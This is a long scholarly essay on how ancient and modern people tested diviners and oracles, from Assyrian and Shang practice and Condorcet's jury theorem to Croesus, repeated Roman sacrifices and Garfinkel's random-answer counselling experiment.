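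*The Early Iron Age Revival of State V* (2018), a blog post, reproduces the translation from the scholarly edition by Hayim Tadmor, Benno Landsberger and Simo Parpola. Square brackets mark the many words the editors supplied where the clay is broken. "Divided them" survives, and so does "so that they could not", followed by the start of a verb. The editors restored the rest of that phrase as a ban on approaching or speaking to one another. "Unanimously" also survives, but the positive answer is a restoration. Further on, Sennacherib tells his successor to do likewise, and there the words "into several groups" are intact. The surviving words therefore establish that he separated the diviners, though some details depend on the restorations.

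It is less certain that the consultation happened. In the same text, Sennacherib complains that Assyrian scribes stopped him from making a new statue of Marduk, the chief god of Babylon, and so shortened his life. He could hardly have written that while alive. Sennacherib had razed Babylon in 689 BC, while Esarhaddon rebuilt it and had to justify the change. *The "Sin of Sargon" and Esarhaddon's Reconception of Sennacherib* (2004) connects the text with that effort. If Esarhaddon's court wrote the text, it may have invented the unanimous diviners, but it evidently expected readers to find separated diviners more convincing than a single group.

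Esarhaddon made a similar claim. In one inscription he asks whether craftsmen should renew the statues of the gods in Ashur, Babylon or Nineveh, and he places separate lists of craftsmen before the diviners. The omens all pointed to Ashur, his dynasty's own city. Before rebuilding the temple there, he consulted both a diviner's bowl and a liver, and the signs in each were a firm yes.

Agreement among groups of diviners could be misleading even if they were truly kept apart. If three groups each answered yes or no at random, all three would agree one time in four. Sennacherib's instructions also don't specify whether each group had its own sheep. Groups that examined the same sheep could catch each other's misreadings, but not a misleading liver. And because Sennacherib's question strongly suggested the answer he wanted, courtiers could agree without talking to one another.

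### Paired questions on Shang oracle bones

The Shang kings ruled part of northern China until about 1046 BC. Their diviners bored hollows into the back of a turtle shell or an ox's shoulder blade, applied heat until cracks appeared on the front, and read the cracks. Afterward they often carved the matter being divined into the shell or bone, and sometimes the king's forecast and the outcome too. David Keightley's *Sources of Shang History* (1978) is the standard guide to these inscriptions.

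Diviners regularly put a matter to the shell in two opposite forms, such as "it will rain" on the right side and "it will not rain" on the left. They usually repeated each form and numbered the cracks, and for some important matters they carved the same pair on a set of five shells. The pairing resembles the Zande reversal, but nobody knows how the diviners combined ten or more cracks into one verdict.

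The linguist Paul Serruys noticed in 1974 that when only one of the two forms contains the particle *qi*, roughly "perhaps", that form describes the outcome the king did not want. Many scholars therefore read the inscriptions as statements that the king tested on the spirits, with his preference showing, rather than as questions.

A well-known pair of statements concerns the coming childbirth of Lady Hao, a wife of King Wu Ding. On one side of the shell the diviner proposed that the birth would be good, and on the other that it might not be. The king read the cracks and declared that the birth would be good on a *ding* day and very auspicious on a *geng* day, two of the ten days in the Shang week. She gave birth 31 days later, on a *jia* day, and the carver recorded the result as "not good" because the child was a girl. This did not contradict the king's forecast, which covered only *ding*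 and *geng* days.

### Three men divine, and two are followed

The "Great Plan", a chapter of the *Book of Documents*, is framed as advice to the first king of the Zhou dynasty, which overthrew the Shang, though most scholars think it was written centuries later. It tells the king to settle doubts by appointing men to divine by turtle shell and by yarrow stalks, which diviners counted out to produce a figure. When three men interpret the result, the king is to follow the two who agree, and at least two always will if the choice is between yes and no.

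In another chapter, the "Metal-Bound Coffer", the king falls ill and his brother, the Duke of Zhou, offers the ancestors his own life in exchange. The duke consults three turtle shells, and all three are favourable. The king recovers the next day.

Under the "Great Plan," a king with major doubts should consult his own mind, his ministers and the common people, as well as the turtle shells and yarrow stalks used in divination.

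| In favour | Against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All five | None | Great concord |
| Turtle, stalks and king | Ministers, people | Favourable |
| Turtle, stalks and ministers | King, people | Favourable |
| Turtle, stalks and people | King, ministers | Favourable |
| King and turtle | Stalks, ministers, people | Favourable for affairs at home, unfavourable abroad |
| King, ministers and people | Turtle, stalks | Favourable to stay still, unfavourable to act |

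The first five rows look like majority voting with extra weight for the turtle oracle. In the last row, however, the two oracles override three human votes, so together they can veto action. The king can lose a vote, but the others cannot ignore him for long because he appoints the diviners.

### What a vote of three can achieve

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose that an odd number $n$ of people answer a yes/no question, that each is right with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

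$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Condorcet's jury theorem states that as people join, $P_n$ rises towards certainty if $p$ is above one half, falls towards zero if $p$ is below one half, and stays at one half if $p$ is exactly one half.

If three diviners are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%, since any of the three may be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such diviners, it would be right about 92% of the time.

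| Each diviner is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% |
| 70% | 78.4% |
| 90% | 97.2% |

If the cracks in a shell or the marks on a sheep's liver have nothing to do with the question, and the diviners add no judgement of their own, the second row applies and a king gains nothing by hiring more diviners. A vote could help only by combining the diviners' own knowledge. They were often experienced courtiers and may have read the signs in the light of what they knew.

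The overall gain from 70% to 78.4% is an average over two very different cases. The three diviners are unanimous 37% of the time, and then they are right in 92.7% of cases. They split two to one the other 63% of the time, and then the majority is right in 0.441 / 0.63 of cases, which is exactly 70%. For any value of $p$, a two-to-one majority is only as reliable as one diviner, because the dissenter cancels one of the two who agree. The king can do no better than follow the two, as the "Great Plan" tells him to, but he should be no more confident than if he had asked one man. The unanimity that Sennacherib reported would be much stronger evidence, provided that the groups were independent.

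Three men trained on the same texts and looking at the same crack are unlikely to judge it independently. If the senior man is right 70% of the time and the other two repeat his answer, the majority is also right 70% of the time, and the vote is always unanimous.

Condorcet's simple version also assumes that all voters are equally good, an assumption a Chinese general had disputed long before. According to the *Zuo Tradition*, a chronicle compiled around the fourth century BC, Luan Shu was commanding the army of the state of Jin in 585 BC and had to decide whether to fight the army of Chu. Only three of his eleven senior officers opposed fighting. Someone quoted the rule about three diviners and urged him to go with the majority. Luan Shu replied that one follows the majority when the advisers are equally good. He sided with the three, whom he considered the best, and withdrew.

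Arithmetic can support Luan Shu's decision. If the eight who wanted to fight were each right 60% of the time, their agreement multiplied the odds in favour of fighting by 1.5 eight times, or by about 26 in total. If the three who opposed it were each right 80% of the time, their agreement multiplied the odds against fighting by 4 three times, or by 64 in total. The odds would then favour the three by about 5 to 2. But Luan Shu had to know who the better judges were, and a commander who decides this after hearing their advice may just be choosing the people who agree with him.

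### When to stop asking

The *Book of Rites*, a collection of texts on proper conduct, limits divination by turtle or stalks to three attempts and says that the two methods should not follow one another. Readers have usually taken this as a ban on turning to the stalks because the turtle gave an unwelcome answer. The "Great Plan" allows both methods but calls for using them together, and it fixes beforehand what each combination of answers means.

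The *Zuo Tradition* shows what the ban was meant to prevent. Duke Xian of Jin wanted to make a woman named Li Ji his principal wife. The turtle was unfavourable and the stalks were favourable, so the duke said he would follow the stalks. His diviner objected that the turtle was more reliable. The duke married her anyway, and her plotting led to the death of his heir.

Rulers sometimes ignored the limit of three as well. In 629 BC the state of Lu divined four times about its great sacrifice to Heaven, failed to get approval and released the animal. In 581 BC it divined five times, again without success. The *Gongyang* commentary states that three attempts accord with ritual and four do not. Lu still gave up in both years, although an oracle that approved half the time would probably have approved well before the fifth attempt.

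The *Yijing*, or *Book of Changes*, is stricter about repeated questions. Its users cast yarrow stalks to select one of 64 hexagrams, figures made of six broken or unbroken lines, each with its own text. The fourth, *Meng*, concerns youthful ignorance. In its text, a young fool seeks out the speaker, who answers the first time but treats a second or third request as disrespect and gives no answer.

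The rule in *Meng* against asking twice stops people from shopping for a better answer, and it also keeps them from finding out how much the answers vary. If all 64 hexagrams are equally likely, a second cast will match the first only once in 64 times, so anyone who asked twice would almost always get a different text. A consultant who obeys the rule never sees this, and one who disobeys has already been told that the second answer does not count. Other traditions excuse their oracles in a similar way. In a poem in the *Book of Songs*, the oracle is silent because the turtles are weary of the questions, and a Zande man compared his oracle to a tired chief.

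### Why failures did not discredit diviners

Assyrian kings asked dated questions about treaties and rebellions, so over the years they must have seen many wrong answers. Excuses for these failures partly explain why divination persisted, as they did among the Azande. In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (2021), Ze Hong and Joseph Henrich treat divination as a technology for getting information and use mathematical models to ask how people could come to overrate it. They identify three further causes: strong prior belief, underreporting of failures, and mistaken inferences about what other people believe.

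Underreporting failures can by itself make an oracle seem much more accurate than it is, even if nobody lies. If an oracle is right half the time, and people mention every success but only one failure in four, a listener will hear of 50 successes and 12 or 13 failures from 100 consultations and conclude that the oracle is right 80% of the time. Failures go unmentioned because they embarrass the diviner, bore the listener and are often easy to blame on the client.

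The ancient records favor predictions that came true and omens that agreed. Keightley found that where the Shang carvers recorded an outcome, it almost always bore out the king's forecast. Esarhaddon's inscriptions describe unanimous omens, while the report with five bad signs and no good ones comes from the palace archive, which the public never saw. Duke Xian's story is in the *Zuo Tradition* because the diviner he ignored was right. If he had come to no harm, the story would probably have been left out.

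Prior belief slows any remaining correction. If people trust an oracle as firmly as if they had seen it succeed in 90 of 100 cases, ten more consultations with five failures lower their estimate only from 90% to about 86%.

The third cause is imitation. People see the king consult his diviners before a campaign and infer that he trusts them, but they do not see him divide the diviners into groups because he suspects collusion. Each onlooker can then take everyone else's participation as evidence that the diviners can be trusted, even if many participants have private doubts.

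Hong (2025) defends this approach at book length in *Divination: A Cognitive Perspective*, arguing that divination is what it appears to be, a way of producing information, usually to help with a decision. Many anthropologists disagree. Hong quotes Martin Holbraad's retort that as a technique for learning about the world, divination would be "an astonishingly bad one", so it must be something else. On such accounts, failures did not matter because accuracy was never the aim. Espírito Santo reports that Victor Turner, for example, saw the basket diviners of the Ndembu in Zambia as social analysts. They shook a basket of figurines, examined which ones ended up on top, and used the result to bring a family's hidden conflicts into the open so that people could deal with them. René Devisch and Filip De Boeck objected that in the basket divination they studied, one social drama often led to others.

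The rules for consulting several diviners support Hong and Henrich's view. A king who only wanted agreement would do best to let his diviners talk until they reached it. Separating them risks an open contradiction, so it makes sense only for someone who wants to know whether the answer is true. Sennacherib's text may be propaganda, but even then it would have persuaded only readers who cared whether the answer was true.

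The social accounts are better at explaining what happened after the answer. A unanimous omen let Esarhaddon restore the statues of Babylon's gods in an Assyrian workshop without seeming to insult either people. A majority vote among three diviners always produces a decision, which was useful whether or not the decision was right, as with the Zande king's oracle.

The Confucian philosopher Xunzi had described both attitudes by the third century BC. He wrote that rulers divine before great decisions to give the decisions proper form, without expecting to get what they ask for. He added that the gentleman sees this as culture, while the common people see it as the work of spirits.

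## Greek and Roman consultants who tested oracles or asked again

Assyrian and Shang kings kept diviners at court, but a Greek city, or a foreign king consulting a Greek god, usually sent envoys to one of many sanctuaries that other people ran. So consultants had less chance to watch the experts at work, and they had to decide which oracles to believe. The best-known story about that choice concerns Croesus, who ruled Lydia, in what is now western Turkey, until about 546 BC.

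### Croesus tests seven oracles

The *Histories*, written by the Greek historian Herodotus in the fifth century BC, describes how King Croesus tested oracles to see which were any good when he was considering an attack on the growing Persian empire. He sent envoys to six Greek oracles and to the oracle of Ammon in Libya. They were to ask, on the hundredth day after their departure, what the king was doing at that moment, and bring back the answers in writing. Croesus waited until they had gone to choose something that nobody would guess. Herodotus reports that he cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid. At Delphi, the priestess who spoke for the god Apollo described the smell of tortoise cooking in bronze with lamb.

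This test is well designed. The envoys did not know the answer, so they could not give it away, and the replies were written down, so nobody could improve them afterwards. Most importantly, Croesus asked an open question, and an oracle was unlikely to guess a tortoise by luck. If he had asked a yes-or-no question, the probability that at least one of seven guessing oracles would be right was 1 − (1/2)<sup>7</sup>, or 99.2%.

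But the test measured the wrong skill. Croesus took an oracle's knowledge of what was happening at that moment in a distant kitchen as proof that it could predict who would win a war. People make the same mistake when they quiz a chatbot on a few facts they already know and then trust its forecast of house prices.

Herodotus also tells of Amasis, a king of Egypt, whose test had the opposite fault. As a young man Amasis was a thief, and when he denied a theft, his accusers would take him to the nearest oracle. Some oracles convicted him and others let him off. Once he was king, he honoured the gods who had convicted him and neglected the temples of the others. He had at least tested the oracles on the kind of question people brought to them. But he was guilty, so an oracle that convicted everybody would have passed. To rule that out, he also needed to test the oracles with innocent suspects.

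Croesus sent lavish gifts to Delphi and to the oracle of the hero Amphiaraus, the two oracles he thought had passed his test. Herodotus writes that the envoys who carried the gifts asked both oracles whether the king should march against Persia and whether he should look for allies. Both replied that if he attacked he would destroy a great empire, and advised him to ally with the strongest of the Greeks. He attacked, fought an indecisive battle and went home. The Persians followed him and took his capital.

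The Roman statesman Cicero pointed out in *On Divination* (44 BC) that the prophecy given to Croesus would have come true whichever side lost. The two oracles' agreement did not help him, because both gave the same ambiguous answer. Still, Croesus had not been foolish. The commentary *Inquiries to Delphi and to Amphiaraus* notes that the advice about allies, combined with the prophecy, pointed clearly to a Persian defeat.

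Croesus sent envoys to Delphi to ask whether Apollo was ashamed of the prophecy. The priestess replied that even a god could not escape fate, and that Croesus was being punished for a murder his ancestor had committed four generations earlier. She said Apollo had delayed the disaster by three years, and that Croesus should have asked whose empire the prophecy meant. Croesus accepted that he was at fault. The priestess blamed the client for the oracle's apparent failure, whereas the Azande blamed witches or bad poison when their oracle failed.

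Few historians now take Herodotus' story of Croesus testing the oracles at face value. Thonemann (2016) observes in *Croesus and the Oracles* that Greeks often checked what a response meant, but that there is no historical parallel for testing an oracle's reliability in this way. Roland Crahay noticed that the oracles in the story were the important ones of Herodotus' day, not of Croesus'. Herodotus also admits that nobody had recorded Amphiaraus' reply, which is odd if that oracle passed the test.

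A column drum found in Thebes in 2005 may explain this. Its verse inscription, from around 500 BC, records that a prophet used divination to find a lost shield that Croesus had dedicated to Amphiaraus. Thonemann argues that Herodotus saw the inscription and inferred the rest of the story, and that the Croesus who dedicated the shield may have been an Athenian aristocrat of the same name. He accepts that Herodotus saw the king's gifts at Delphi. Those gifts suggest a motive for the story's ending, since Delphi had taken a fortune from a man its advice had apparently ruined.

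Some scholars read Croesus's test of the oracles as a lesson in impiety, or as something only foreigners did. In Xenophon's later version, Croesus regrets the test, saying that even gentlemen dislike people who distrust them. In Herodotus, however, Apollo complains that Croesus asked too few questions but never objects to being tested.

### Athens asks for a better answer

Consultants commonly asked an oracle a second question, often to fill in a detail. When Delphi told the Spartans to bring home the bones of the hero Orestes, they went back to ask where the bones were. But the Athenians who consulted Delphi as the Persians prepared to invade Greece in 480 BC asked again because they wanted a more favorable answer.

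According to Herodotus, the priestess Aristonice first told the envoys to flee to the ends of the earth because fire and war would ruin everything. They despaired until Timon, a prominent Delphian, advised them to go back carrying branches, as people did when they begged for mercy. They did so and asked Apollo for "some better answer", adding that otherwise they would stay in the temple until they died.

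A consultant who will not leave without a better answer has decided in advance to stop once he gets one. The envoys also told the priestess what they wanted to hear. Even so, the second reply upheld the first, repeating that the enemy would capture all of Attica, the territory of Athens. It added that a wooden wall would survive to protect the Athenians, and ended by saying that "divine Salamis", an island near the city, would bring death to women's sons.

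In Athens, some of the older men thought the wooden wall was the thorn hedge that had once surrounded the Acropolis, the city's fortified hill. Others thought it meant the fleet. The professional interpreters agreed that it meant the fleet, but they took the line about Salamis to predict a defeat and advised the Athenians to leave the country without a fight. The politician Themistocles replied that a god who foresaw Athenian deaths would have called the island cruel, not divine. The assembly preferred his reading. Most people left the city, which the Persians burned, and the Greek fleet won at Salamis. A few Athenians barricaded the Acropolis with planks and doors, and the Persians killed them.

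The second answer could be read as advising a siege, a sea battle or, according to the interpreters, emigration, so the Athenians had to choose their strategy by debate. They had recently built a large fleet, which gave Themistocles a strong case whatever the verse meant. The second answer was useful because it gave them options to debate, whereas the first had offered only flight. Some historians suspect that somebody wrote or improved the lines about Salamis after the battle.

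In another of Herodotus' stories, asking again produced the same bad advice. The Persians demanded that the city of Cyme hand over a refugee, and the oracle at Branchidae told the citizens to do it. One citizen, Aristodicus, suspected the envoys of lying about the answer, so he went to ask in person and got the same reply. He then drove the birds from their nests around the temple. When a voice protested, he asked how the god could protect his own refugees but order Cyme to surrender theirs. The god answered that he had given the order so that the citizens would perish sooner for their impiety and never again ask such a question. Aristodicus learned this by challenging the answer, after repeating the question had failed.

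### Agesipolis asks whether Apollo agrees with his father

In 388 BC King Agesipolis of Sparta was about to invade Argos. The Argives habitually announced a holy truce whenever a Spartan army approached, moving their festivals to suit. Xenophon, who lived through these wars, writes that Agesipolis went to the oracle of Zeus at Olympia and asked whether he could piously ignore a truce that the Argives claimed unjustly. Zeus said that he could. Agesipolis then went straight to Delphi and asked Apollo whether he agreed with his father, Zeus, and Apollo said that he did.

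Both questions were loaded. The first contained the king's case against the Argives. The second did not mention the merits of the truce, and it invited a son to contradict his father. Aristotle used the second question in his *Rhetoric* as an example of arguing from a judgement that it would be shameful to oppose, though most manuscripts attribute the question to a man named Hegesippus.

If Apollo endorsed whatever Zeus had said, his agreement added nothing, like that of junior diviners who repeat their senior's answer. Agesipolis could have gotten an independent second opinion by asking Delphi his first question without mentioning Olympia.

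The Athenians once went further to keep their own wishes out of a question. In 352 BC they wanted to know whether to lease out some sacred land at Eleusis or leave it untilled. They wrote the two options on identical sheets of tin, rolled them up, shook them in a jar and sealed one in a gold jug and the other in a silver one. Their envoys then asked Apollo which jug to follow. Nobody at Delphi could have known which answer would please the Athenians, and the envoys could not have hinted at it.

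Historians disagree about whether Agesipolis was being cynical. Michael Flower suggests that a Greek could arrange a consultation to get the result he wanted without compromising his beliefs or seeing it as manipulation. A second god's approval was certainly useful to Agesipolis in other ways too. His soldiers might have feared to break a truce, and after two gods had approved, no rival could easily accuse him of impiety or of bribing a priest. He also took some signs seriously. When an earthquake struck on his first evening in Argive territory, he told his men that it would have been a warning had it come before they crossed the border, but was now an encouragement. After lightning later killed men in his camp and a sacrificed animal's liver turned out to lack a lobe, he took the army home.

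### Sacrificing until the signs are good

Roman magistrates also looked for the gods' consent in the organs of the animals they sacrificed. If the signs were bad, the magistrate could kill another animal and look again. Modern textbooks often describe Romans as routinely repeating the sacrifice until the signs were acceptable.

The main evidence is Livy's account of the first day of the consular year 176 BC. The consul Petilius sacrificed an ox to Jupiter and found that its liver lacked the lobe called the "head". The Senate told him to try again. His colleague Cornelius then left the meeting and came back looking shaken, because the liver of his own ox had dissolved in the cooking pot. Petilius reported that he had failed with three oxen. The Senate ordered the sacrifices to continue until the gods accepted them. All eventually did except Salus, the goddess of safety, and both consuls died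 later that year.

This looks more like an emergency than routine. Petilius went back to the Senate instead of carrying on, and Livy writes that the senators were terrified. Livy's phrase for sacrificing until the gods accept occurs nowhere else in surviving Latin literature. Other accounts usually mention only one or two repetitions, and some end with the signs still bad. Some stories do describe longer runs. Before the battle of Pydna in 168 BC, the general Aemilius Paullus is said to have sacrificed twenty animals to Hercules without success before finding good signs in the twenty-first.

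If each sacrifice has a probability $q$ of looking favourable, whatever the merits of the plan, the probability of at least one good omen in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 30%, a magistrate who sacrifices up to five victims gets a good omen 83% of the time, since 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 0.83. The Chinese limit of three attempts would lower this to 66%.

The same thing happens if the omens contain real information. Suppose a victim looks favourable 60% of the time when the plan is good and 30% of the time when it is bad. A good omen from a single victim then doubles the odds that the plan is good. The last column of the table shows the factor by which the odds are multiplied when a magistrate stops at the first good omen and reports only that he got one.

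| Most victims allowed | Good omen for a bad plan | Good omen for a good plan | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 51% | 84% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 66% | 94% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 99% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 97% | over 99.9% | 1.03 |

The magistrate misleads his listeners by leaving out the failures. If he reported that the first four sacrificed animals gave bad omens and the fifth a good one, they could work out that such a run is almost five times as likely for a bad plan as for a good one. The same animals that seemed to approve the plan would then be strong evidence against it.

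### Cicero's objection

Cicero wrote that choosing a sacrificial victim was almost like throwing dice. Diviners considered a liver without a head the deadliest sign of all, yet the next victim was often entirely favourable. Cicero asked what had become of the first warning, and how the gods had changed their minds so suddenly.

In the dialogue *On Divination*, Cicero argues against his brother Quintus, who defends divination with Stoic arguments. The Stoics explained the signs in entrails by saying either that a divine power guides the choice of animal or that the organs change at the moment of sacrifice. Cicero replied to the first explanation that when he sent a slave to market for a lamb, he would have to believe that a god had led the slave to the one with the right entrails. On the second, he said, the same bullock would have a complete liver if one man chose it and a defective one if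 another did. Neither explanation shows why a second sacrifice a few minutes later should give a different message.

He made a related point against the philosopher Democritus, who thought that entrails could at least foretell the harvest. If they could, the entrails of all the cattle in a district should look alike at the same time. When one ox has a smooth, full liver and another a rough, shrunken one on the same day, neither liver can be a sign of the harvest.

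Believers have a better defence of repeating a sacrifice than the ones Cicero reports. The sacrifice was also a gift, and John Scheid, a historian of Roman religion, has argued that further victims could win over gods who were at first reluctant. The second answer would then differ because the situation had changed. But on that view a good omen shows that the gods have accepted the latest ox, which is evidence about the plan only if their goodwill affects what happens. Early refusals should also not matter once the gods accept a later victim, yet Annie Vigourt points out that Roman writers of the imperial period still treated a bad first sign as ominous after later victims had been offered.

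Repeating the sacrifice on another day is easier to defend, because "should we march today?" can have a new answer tomorrow. In 400 BC Xenophon was one of the leaders of a Greek mercenary army stranded on the Black Sea coast, short of food. He sacrificed up to three times a day, but the omens for leaving camp stayed bad. Some soldiers suspected that he had persuaded the seer to report bad omens, so he invited anyone who wished to come and watch. Another officer lost patience and led about 2,000 men out to find supplies, and enemy cavalry killed some 500 of them. When Xenophon next sacrificed, the first victim was favourable. One raid that went badly is poor evidence that the omens were right, but Xenophon did answer the suspicion about him by sacrificing in the open.

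### What a test of accuracy leaves out

Most recent scholarship has studied divination for such social and political effects. In *Ancient Divination and Experience*, Driediger-Murphy and Eidinow accept that this work has revealed a great deal, but warn that it can obscure the people who consulted the gods and what the experience was like for them. Livy's senators, for example, were frightened, and explaining the sacrifices as political theatre or counting correct predictions would miss that fear.

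Cicero saw that divination had political uses. Roman law forbade elections when Jupiter sent thunder or lightning, and he suspected that earlier generations had wanted an excuse for sometimes not holding them. He also tells how Hannibal, the Carthaginian general, urged his host King Prusias to go to war, and the king said he did not dare because the entrails were unfavorable. Hannibal asked whether he trusted a piece of ox meat more than a veteran commander. That question is hard to answer if the entrails were only meant to give accurate advice, but they may also have given Prusias a way to refuse a famous general without arguing with him about war.

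## Random answers that people made sense of

Cicero compared choosing a sacrificial victim to throwing dice. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel gave students personal advice without telling them that it came entirely from chance. He described the results in a 1959 conference paper. A version appeared in a book in 1962 and again in his *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), and the full paper appeared as *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 2019).

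Garfinkel was interested in a habit that the sociologist Karl Mannheim had called the documentary method of interpretation. Someone who uses it treats a remark as a sign of an underlying pattern, such as the speaker's opinion, and then uses the supposed pattern to interpret the next remark. Garfinkel thought that everyone does this, including sociologists when they turn interviews into findings. He set up an exaggerated case, which he called a demonstration, to watch people use the method.

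### Ten students and a hidden adviser

Ten undergraduates were told that the Department of Psychiatry was exploring new ways to advise people on personal problems. Each met alone with a man posing as a student counsellor in training. The undergraduate described a serious problem, then asked the counsellor, who was in the next room, at least ten yes/no questions over an intercom. After each answer, the undergraduate unplugged the intercom so that the counsellor could not hear, and recorded comments on tape.

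The counsellor waited for a standard interval after each question and then gave the next answer on a list. Garfinkel had drawn up the list beforehand from a table of random numbers, and students who asked the same number of questions got the same answers in the same order. In the two sessions he printed in full, one student was worried about his girlfriend and the other about his physics degree, but the first nine answers they received were the same.

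| | Answer | Student with a girlfriend | Physics student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Should I go on dating her? | Should I change my major? |
| 2 | Yes | Should I discuss it further with my father? | Can I get a physics degree if I have to take nuclear physics? |
| 3 | Yes | If he agrees but seems not to mean it, should I still date her? | Can I improve my study habits? |
| 4 | Yes | Should my mother talk to him? | Do I have enough incentive to get the degree? |
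| 5 | No | Should I tell her about the trouble at home? | Can I study successfully at home? |
| 6 | No | If we planned to marry, should I ask her to convert? | Should I study at school every evening? |
| 7 | Yes | Should we raise our children in a neutral religion? | Should I study in the campus library? |
| 8 | No | Should we move away from our parents? | Can I develop good enough study habits? |
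| 9 | No | Should we tell our children about the difference, or let them think we always shared a religion? | Can I still get a physics degree? |

The first student was Jewish, his girlfriend was not, and he suspected that his father disliked the relationship. When the adviser's first answer was to stop dating her, he thought an outsider might see things he could not. The third answer was to keep dating her. He had expected a no, and supposed that the adviser did not know how sensitive his father was. He did not mention that the adviser had already told him to stop. In his seventh question he asked how to raise the couple's children.

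His ninth question offered two choices, so neither yes nor no could answer it. The adviser said no. He took this as a rejection of the second choice and agreed that the children should know, since they would find out anyway. Summing up, he said, "I heard what I wanted to hear in most of the situations." He regretted that the adviser did not know the people involved, but he found the answers helpful and thought the adviser had been aware of the situation.

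### The physics student

The second student's grades were too low for a physics degree, and he was thinking of switching to mathematics, where he had also failed several courses. The early answers encouraged him to stay in physics. Then the experimenter answered that he could not develop good study habits after all and would not get the degree. "What should I do? Are you still there?" the student asked. The experimenter departed from the list to say that he was still there.

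In *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers*, the anthropologist David Zeitlyn explains why the student's confidence failed at that moment. The first answer meant he should stay in physics. If he assumed that anyone who can't get a physics degree should change subject, that answer implied he could get one, but the ninth meant he could not. Zeitlyn argues that the student treated the contradiction as a rejection of his question. People do the same in conversation when they ask "Shall we go to the pub?" and a friend replies "Have you looked in your diary?"

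The student's next question fits this reading. Instead of asking which subject to study, he asked whether he should quit school, and the answer was yes. The two answers about physics and mathematics did not strictly contradict each other, because a student can be unsuited to physics and no better off in mathematics. The second and ninth answers clashed more directly, since one was that he would get a physics degree and the other was that he would not. But by the ninth question he had told the adviser much more about himself.

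He then asked whether he would get a commission in the Air Force, which he said normally required a degree, and the answer was yes. When he asked whether he would ever get a degree in anything, the answer was no. He concluded that it would be foolish to keep working toward a degree, that he would get the commission somehow, and that inventing, the work he wanted to do, did not require a degree. He also came close to guessing what had happened, saying that the conversation was like asking yourself a question, giving yourself a yes or no, and thinking out reasons for it.

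### How the students handled contradictions

All ten students got through the session without difficulty and spoke afterwards of the advice they had received. None arrived with a fixed list of questions, and each answer suggested the next question. When an answer puzzled them, they waited for later ones to make it clear. They also credited the adviser with thoughts that they had put into their own questions. After his sixth question, the physics student reported that the adviser had told him not to come to school to study, although the adviser had only said no.

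Garfinkel found that when answers contradicted each other, students decided that the adviser had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind, did not know enough about the details, or needed the question put another way. Like the Zande excuses for a failed oracle, these explanations let students keep trusting the adviser. Chatbot users rely on the last one when they blame their own prompt for a bad answer. The explanations are sensible for a human counsellor, who does learn more as a conversation goes on.

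Some students suspected a trick, but fewer tested for one. All the suspicious students were reluctant to act on their suspicion, and while it lasted they did not want to continue. Their suspicion faded if the next answers made sense, especially if those answers agreed with what the student already thought and wanted to do. Zeitlyn, summarizing these findings, goes a little further than Garfinkel and says that students did not test for a trick at all.

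The suspicious students thought the adviser was deceiving them and took his answers as evidence of it. They found it very hard to grasp that the answers had nothing to do with their questions, and they were intensely chagrined when Garfinkel told them. But most then criticized the procedure as a poor way of giving advice. They still believed that was what he was studying.

A student could have tested the adviser by asking five questions with known answers, such as whether the student was married. An adviser who answers at random gets all five right only one time in 32. But the test would have used half of the ten questions, and students who thought they were talking to a counsellor had no reason to check whether he was listening.

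### What an experiment without a control group can show

Garfinkel had no control group of students who went through the same procedure with a counsellor who really answered their questions. His experiment therefore shows that people can come away feeling advised when nobody has advised them, but not how much difference the randomness made or whether people can tell random answers from real ones. Students with a real counsellor might have found the answers much more helpful, noticed fewer contradictions, or become suspicious less often.

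Ten students is also a small group. If a quarter of all students would have found the random answers too baffling to continue, a group of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. Garfinkel seldom gives numbers, using phrases such as "typically" and "many subjects" instead, so readers cannot tell how often students explained a contradiction in each way. The students also had good reason to interpret the answers charitably. A university department had promised them that the counsellor would do his best, the yes/no format gave him no chance to explain his answers, and volunteers in experiments tend to carry on with odd tasks because they assume there is a purpose.

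The sociologist Peter McHugh's *Defining the Situation* (1968) describes Garfinkel's experiment with further examples, as Zeitlyn notes. McHugh seems to have been the voice on the intercom, since the student with the girlfriend calls his adviser "Mr. McHugh" in Garfinkel's transcript. He used the material to study what he called emergence, the way later events change the meaning of earlier ones. The book is therefore not an independent repetition of the experiment, and it does not include the missing comparison.

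To measure how much of the sense people find in answers is their own invention, an experimenter would need at least two randomly assigned groups, one getting random answers and the other getting answers from a real counsellor limited to yes and no. If both groups rated the advice equally useful, the students would have been supplying most of its value themselves. A third group that knew its answers were random could show how much that value depends on believing that a person is answering.

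### Spider divination among the Mambila

Zeitlyn considers Garfinkel's paper the most important contribution to the study of divination since Evans-Pritchard's book on the Azande, although the paper never mentions divination. In both Garfinkel's study and divination, people believe they are having a conversation with something that is not conversing. Zeitlyn used Garfinkel's findings to interpret the divination he had watched among the Mambila, who live on both sides of the border between Nigeria and Cameroon. He did his fieldwork in Somié, a Cameroonian village of about a thousand people, most of whom belonged to a Catholic or Protestant church.

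Mambila men divine with a spider or, more often, a land crab that lives in a burrow. The diviner surrounds the hole with an old pot with its base knocked out, puts a stick on one side and a stone on the other, and lays two marked cards cut from leaves over the hole. He taps the pot and tells the animal to take the stick if one thing is true and the stone if another is. Then he covers the pot and waits ten to twenty minutes for the animal to come out and disturb the cards. A card moved to the stick selects the first alternative, and one moved to the stone selects the second. If one card goes each way, the diviner usually rejects the result as uninformative.

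Two diviners could read the same pattern of cards differently. The cards are shaped like arrowheads, and many diviners think that a card lying on the stick but pointing at the stone selects the stone. At least one diviner ignored where the cards pointed and looked at whether they had turned over.

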